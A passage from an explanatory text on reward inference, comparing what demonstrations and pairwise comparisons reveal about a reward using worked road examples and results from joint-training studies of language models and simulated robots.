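| Learn both, with no such start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Assume nearly optimal choice, with exact planning | 96 | 48 | 72 |

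Learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption, but the gain was limited to a few cases. Without noise, assuming optimal choice worked just as well. With noise, when the planner was learned from known rewards, nearly all of its gain over the Boltzmann assumption came from the two hyperbolic discounters, where the score rose from about 76% to 99%. The neural network was also a poor planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the score from 87% to 98%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from approximate planning, at least with the networks of the time.

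The impossibility result would lead us to expect the failure without an optimal start. For an optimal demonstrator, the version without that start correctly predicted 72% of actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. But the rewards inferred without the optimal start were nearly worthless. That version's score was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the network had learned to predict actions without using the reward, like the planner that ignores it.

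A model of a person can predict their actions well and still have the wrong reward. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a slight error about how the task leads to the goal might bring it below 99%. A program that selects the most accurate model would then choose the wrong reward.

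Steinhardt and Evans also show how much modeling a short list of biases can help. In their simulation, a person has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a program that assumes optimal choice with some noise assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finally does it, the program treats the whole record as noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it began. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the person not caring.

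Assumptions can enter even before the inference starts. If a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex, the blow may or may not reveal something about what the pilot values. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the software used to recognise actions in video will determine whether the blow is treated as evidence of those values. The inference program can't correct that choice later, because it never observes the mental process behind the blow.

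### Calibrating on known rewards

Known rewards are especially useful for comparisons, because a few questions can settle the sign of β. Suppose a labeller has β = 1 or β = −1 with equal probability, and we know that one clip is worth 2 more than another to them. Each time they pick the better clip, the odds that β is positive rise by a factor of 7.4, so three correct answers make the odds about 400 to 1. This requires that the labeller treat the test questions like the others and that we know what they want on the test pairs, as Knox and colleagues did in their delivery game.

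Calibrating a demonstrator is harder, because one number isn't enough to describe a planner. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so a planner learned from someone's chess may not describe how they manage their money. Even when a planner is perfect and its reward is known, its past choices may not fully reveal its beliefs, as with the medical AI that Bellot and colleagues describe.

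Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume, for one kind of learner, only that the person has no regret in the long run. That assumption is enough to rule out the reversed reward. A traveller who settles on the good route has no long-run regret under the true reward, but under the reversed one they would lose 2 every morning by not taking the poor route. The assumption doesn't rule out a reward of 1 for whatever the traveller ends up doing.

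## What is gained by using both kinds of data?

Demonstrations and comparisons can each provide information about the reward that the other doesn't. Skalse and colleagues call two data sources incomparable if each can distinguish some pair of reward functions that the other can't. They prove that two such sources together always leave less ambiguity than either one alone, because a reward function has to fit both sets of data and each set rules out some reward functions that the other allows.

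However, they add that most data sources seem to leave similar kinds of ambiguity in a single environment. With unlimited data, noisy comparisons of segments of any length determine the whole reward, so demonstrations add nothing. Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories leave some potential shaping undetermined, but demonstrations leave that shaping and more undetermined. Demonstrations can therefore remove ambiguity only when the comparisons are more limited, for example because all the segments have the same length or the labeller never errs.

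### A constant and a potential

Suppose a labeller with β = 1 compares only single roads. These clips are all the same length, so adding a constant c to every reward would not change the answers, and they leave c undetermined. The rewards could be c for the junction road, 2 + c for the direct road, 3 + c for the good road and 1 + c for the poor one.

A traveller who follows the maximum causal entropy rule supplies the missing number. At the first fork, the log-odds of taking the junction road are 1.13. They equal the junction road's reward plus the soft value of the junction, minus the direct road's reward:

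1.13 = c + (3.13 + c) − (2 + c) = 1.13 + c.

So c must be 0, and all four rewards are known.

We can also see this from the changes that each source allows. If the start has potential Φ₁ and the junction has potential Φ₂, shaping adds Φ₂ − Φ₁ to the junction road, −Φ₁ to the direct road and −Φ₂ to the good and poor roads. The labeller would miss these changes only if all four were equal. The first two are equal only if Φ₂ = 0. The changes to the good and poor roads are then zero, so the other two must be zero as well.

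Behaviour alone can't determine the best road during the roadworks. Neither can single-road comparisons, because if c were 2, the machine would wrongly take the junction road. Using both kinds of data gives the right route during the roadworks and on the usual map.

The argument depends on the routes having different numbers of steps. If every route took two steps, neither kind of data would reveal the constant, but the constant wouldn't change which route is best on that map.

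Behaviour also helps when the labeller makes no mistakes. Perfect comparisons of segments show only that the junction road is worth nothing and that the poor, direct and good roads are worth more, in that order, which isn't enough to choose a road during the roadworks. If we add the noisy traveller's behaviour, the three rewards must be 1 + x, 2 + x and 3 + x, where x is greater than −1 because the poor road is worth more than nothing. During the roadworks, the junction road is then worth (3 + x)/2 on average. The direct road is worth 2 + x, which is higher for every allowed x, so we can choose it without knowing x.

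### When the two people differ

These results assume that the traveller and the labeller have the same reward and that the program knows both inverse temperatures. Suppose the labeller's is really 1/3, but the program assumes 1 for both people. The answers then make every gap between roads look a third of its true size. If the program takes the gaps from the labeller and the constant from the traveller's choices at the first fork, it infers these rewards:

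| | Junction road | Direct road | Good road | Poor road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Inferred reward | 0.38 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 0.71 |

During the roadworks, the junction road seems to be worth 1.07 and the direct road 1.05. The machine takes the junction road and gets an average return of 1.5 instead of 2.

In this case the problem can be detected from the data, because the inferred rewards predict that the traveller takes the good road at the junction 66% of the time, but the actual figure is 88%. The traveller and the labeller have both chosen between the good road and the poor one, so a program that allows them different inverse temperatures can infer that the traveller's is three times the labeller's. Only the overall scale of the reward then remains unknown.

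No such warning appears if the labeller judges by regret but the program assumes return. The program then learns the optimal advantages instead of the reward, as described earlier. These are the true reward with potential shaping added, so they also reproduce the traveller's behaviour exactly. One reward fits both data sets perfectly, yet the machine still takes the wrong road during the roadworks. Agreement between the two sources is therefore weak evidence that the model of the human is right.

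### Fitting one reward to both

The simplest way to use both kinds of data is to multiply their likelihoods. In early robotics work, Palan and colleagues (2019) and Bıyık and colleagues (2022) did this with Bayesian methods. They combined demonstrations with comparisons that the robot chose to ask about, and assumed the reward was a weighted sum of hand-picked features.

Choosing questions after seeing the demonstrations avoids uninformative ones. In the earlier example, three rewards fitted the traveller's usual behaviour equally well. Comparing the junction road with the direct road could separate them, but comparing whole routes could not. If the three rewards start equally likely, a single answer favouring the direct road raises the probability of the true reward from 33% to 75%.

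Even when both sources have the same ambiguity, adding data from either reduces the random error. With two options and the same inverse temperature, a demonstration provides exactly as much information as a comparison, and with three options it provides more. A hundred recorded trips on the road map give a standard error of about 0.24 for the gap between the good and direct routes, and about 0.36 for the gap between the good and poor routes. To match both figures, a labeller would have to answer about 91 questions on the first pair and 76 on the second. But answering a question can take a few seconds, while a trip may take all morning.

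Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, apply the same idea to neural networks. They look for the reward R that maximises

w · (log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the best policy for R) + (log-likelihood of the comparisons under R),

where w sets the weight of the demonstrations. As in other inverse reinforcement learning, the first term requires planning. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

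1. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward.
2. Draw a demonstration, one of the policy's own outputs and a labelled comparison.
3. Change the reward to raise the demonstration's score relative to the policy's output, and the preferred option's score relative to the rejected one.

Li and colleagues prove that this method approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the fit, though it may not be the best fit overall. Zeng and colleagues point out that the method differs from their inverse reinforcement learning algorithm only in using a second data set. If the demonstrations are given no weight, the reward no longer depends on the policy, and the method becomes ordinary RLHF.

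### What the standard pipeline does with demonstrations

Ordinary RLHF also uses demonstrations, but only to train the starting model. Li and colleagues analyze this pipeline for a fixed list of responses. Fine-tuning makes the model produce each response as often as it appears in the demonstrations, and these probabilities imply a reward. The pipeline then fits a second reward to the comparisons, and the final policy follows the sum of the two.

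They illustrate this with two equally good responses. The table shows how often each method would give the first one.

| Demonstrations of each response | Comparisons won by each | Standard pipeline | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 6 and 4 | 60% | 51% |
| 6 and 4 | 50 and 50 | 60% | 51% |

The joint fit pools all 110 observations, so ten unrepresentative ones have little effect. The standard pipeline gives the small data set as much influence as the large one. Developers could fix the first case by raising λ, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which reduces the influence of the comparisons. That wouldn't help in the second case, because the error is in the starting model and the comparisons provide no evidence for moving away from it.

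This example measures how closely a policy matches people's choice probabilities, not how much reward it earns. The two responses are equally good, so giving one of them 60% of the time loses no reward. Adding the rewards can even help the policy earn more. If both data sets correctly show a gap of 1, the combined gap is 2, and the policy gives the better response 88% of the time instead of 73%.

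Missing options are a more serious problem for the pipeline. *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, describes a simulation with 50 options. The 2,000 demonstrations included only the first 45, while every pair of options had 200 comparisons. Fine-tuning gave the last five a probability of zero. RLHF then multiplies each option's probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so theirs stayed at zero however well they did in the comparisons. The joint fit did not have this problem.

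The true rewards in this simulation were almost equal, so each covered option should have had a probability of about 2%, but got about 2.2%. The 245,000 comparisons, more than 100 for every demonstration, should have been enough on their own to get the right answer. With fewer comparisons, the joint fit would have introduced its own error by treating the absence of the last five options from the demonstrations as evidence that the demonstrator disliked them.

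### Games and simulated robots

In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using both demonstrations and preferences between trajectories. Li and colleagues credit them with first combining the two, and say the combination worked substantially better than either kind of data alone.

Rankings make it possible to learn from poor demonstrations how to do better than the demonstrator, which Brown and colleagues set out to do in 2019. Suppose someone drives along an empty road three times, at 20, 30 and 40 km/h. A program that assumes the driver was doing nearly their best will infer that they like to drive at about 30. If the driver also ranks the faster trips higher, a reward that increases with speed fits the data, and a machine can improve on all three trips by driving at 50. But that reward is even higher at 150 km/h, although the driver ranked no trip faster than 40.

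Li and colleagues used a similar procedure to create data for three simulated robots. They trained an expert on the true reward and saved copies of it at different stages. The best copies supplied 10,000 demonstrations, and the weaker ones supplied 20,000 comparisons. The table gives the average true return of each kind of data.

| Robot | Rejected option | Preferred option | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
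| Hopper | 2,345 | 3,025 | 3,560 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,226 | 9,434 | 11,635 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 5,092 | 5,453 |

Joint training ended with a higher true return than RLHF on all three robots, even though it started from a random policy and RLHF started from a policy cloned from the demonstrations. Joint training also beat a method similar to DPO for tasks with many steps.

Both main methods had the same data, so the result supports using demonstrations to fit the reward as well as to train the starting policy. It doesn't show that demonstrations are a better kind of evidence than comparisons, because the demonstrations here also showed better behaviour. Comparisons between the expert's best runs and its weaker ones might have supplied much of the same information. The reason for RLHF's poor result is also uncertain. The earlier version of the paper says cloning gave it a bad start, but the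 later version says the start could be good.

### Rewards from demonstrations in language models

Fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations is behaviour cloning, in which errors are known to compound over long tasks. After one mistake, the model must continue from text that no demonstrator would have written, which makes further mistakes more likely. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites results showing that the upper bound on the error can grow with the square of the length, so a response ten times as long could have a hundred times the error.

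They instead use the method described earlier, which alternates between learning a reward, with the model's own outputs as the rejected side of each comparison, and training the model. They suggest two possible reasons why RLHF usually beats fine-tuning: a reward model may generalise better than a policy, and the model learns from text it wrote itself. Both would apply to this method.

In the first experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters learned to summarise posts from 10,000 example summaries. Another language model compared its summaries with those of the model that wrote the examples. Its summaries won 24% of the comparisons after fine-tuning and 33% after training with the learned reward.

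The examples in this experiment came from a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF on human preferences, although the paper's subtitle describes alignment "without explicit human preferences". The smaller model needed no comparisons of its own because the examples already reflected human preferences.

The second experiment used a dialogue data set, UltraChat, and a model with 7 billion parameters. Two rounds of the method raised the model's score on a test of two-turn conversations from 5.37 to 6.60 out of 10. A rival method, SPIN, also treats the model's own outputs as the rejected side, but it uses the DPO loss without a separate reward model. SPIN reached 6.16 after one round and fell to 3.29 after the second. Labelling every demonstration as the winner can therefore make a model worse if training goes on too long, though the method with a separate reward model avoided this for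 at least two rounds.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* compares its method only with others that use demonstrations alone, so it doesn't show whether demonstrations can replace comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* also proposes learning from demonstrations only, because preference data have noisy labels, are expensive to collect and raise privacy concerns. It distinguishes mass-covering methods, which try to reproduce everything the demonstrators do, from mode-seeking ones, which concentrate on what they do most. If half the demonstrators answer a complaint with a formal apology and half with a joke, a small model trained to cover both may produce an awkward mixture. A model trained with a mode-seeking method would settle on one style and lose the other.

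### Demonstrations, comparisons or both?

Two of these studies are roughly comparable. Li and colleagues and Zeng, Liu and colleagues both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, used UltraChat for demonstrations and tested their reward models on RewardBench. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, so guessing would get 50%.

| Reward learned from | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
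|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 79.6% | 62.7% | 48.9% | 87.9% | 69.8% |
| Comparisons | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| Both | 94.4% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

The first row comes from Zeng, Liu and colleagues and the other two from Li and colleagues, so differences in training may explain part of the gap between the first row and the others. Even so, there is a clear pattern by category that is not visible in the averages. The reward learned from demonstrations did much better on reasoning and much worse on chat and safety. Adding demonstrations to comparisons improved reasoning, made little difference to safety and slightly lowered both chat scores. On the hard chat questions, the reward learned from both kinds of data did worse than either of the others.

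The model's safety score fell from 62% to 49% after it learned a reward from demonstrations. Li and colleagues observe that demonstrations alone can't show precisely where the boundary between permissible and impermissible actions lies, which may explain the drop. A demonstrator shows good answers, and the only bad answers in the training data are the model's own. If neither the demonstrator nor the model ever gives dangerous instructions, the data contains no examples from which the reward model could learn to score them badly. Preference data can include such examples, because a labeller can be shown a dangerous answer and reject it.

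The policies differed less than the rewards. On the five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks that both studies scored the same way, the starting model averaged 60.4%, the model trained on demonstrations alone 62.9%, the model trained with DPO on comparisons 63.3%, and the jointly trained model 64.9%.

On the full set of six benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, joint training beat DPO by 1.6 points. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Joint training also generated new responses, scored them with the current reward and trained on the best and worst, while DPO used a fixed set of comparisons. Part of joint training's advantage could therefore come from the new responses rather than from using both kinds of data.

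Li and colleagues found a larger difference in an experiment with 1-billion-parameter models and 10,000 demonstrations. An existing reward model scored the results.

| Method | With 5,000 comparisons | With 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SPIN (demonstrations only) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Joint training | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Doubling the number of comparisons helped RLHF much more than it helped joint training, which suggests that most of the joint method's score came from the demonstrations. The demonstrations were unusual in that a language model had written them and labellers had preferred them to alternatives in comparisons. According to the earlier version of the paper, the researchers had also selected the 10,000 responses that scored highest under the reward model later used to evaluate the results. A method that learned more from those responses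 was bound to do well on that measure, whatever people would have thought of its answers.

A smaller experiment on film reviews also used the best outputs as demonstrations and the weaker ones as comparisons, but it does show one benefit of joint training directly. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the jointly learned reward gave the final model's reviews a distribution of scores close to that of the true reward. The reward from RLHF did not, probably because the reviews it had to score were much better than any in its comparisons. Joint training included demonstrations of that quality and kept comparing them with the model's latest output.

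How much weight to give the demonstrations is an open question. Li and colleagues tried three values of this weight, w, in a version of their method that adds the demonstrations directly to the DPO loss. The average score over the six benchmarks was 63.5% with w at 0.01, 63.8% at 0.001 and 64.3% at 0.0001. With w at zero the loss is the same as DPO's, and DPO scored 63.2%. These differences are small, but they suggest that a light weight on demonstrations was enough when comparisons were plentiful.
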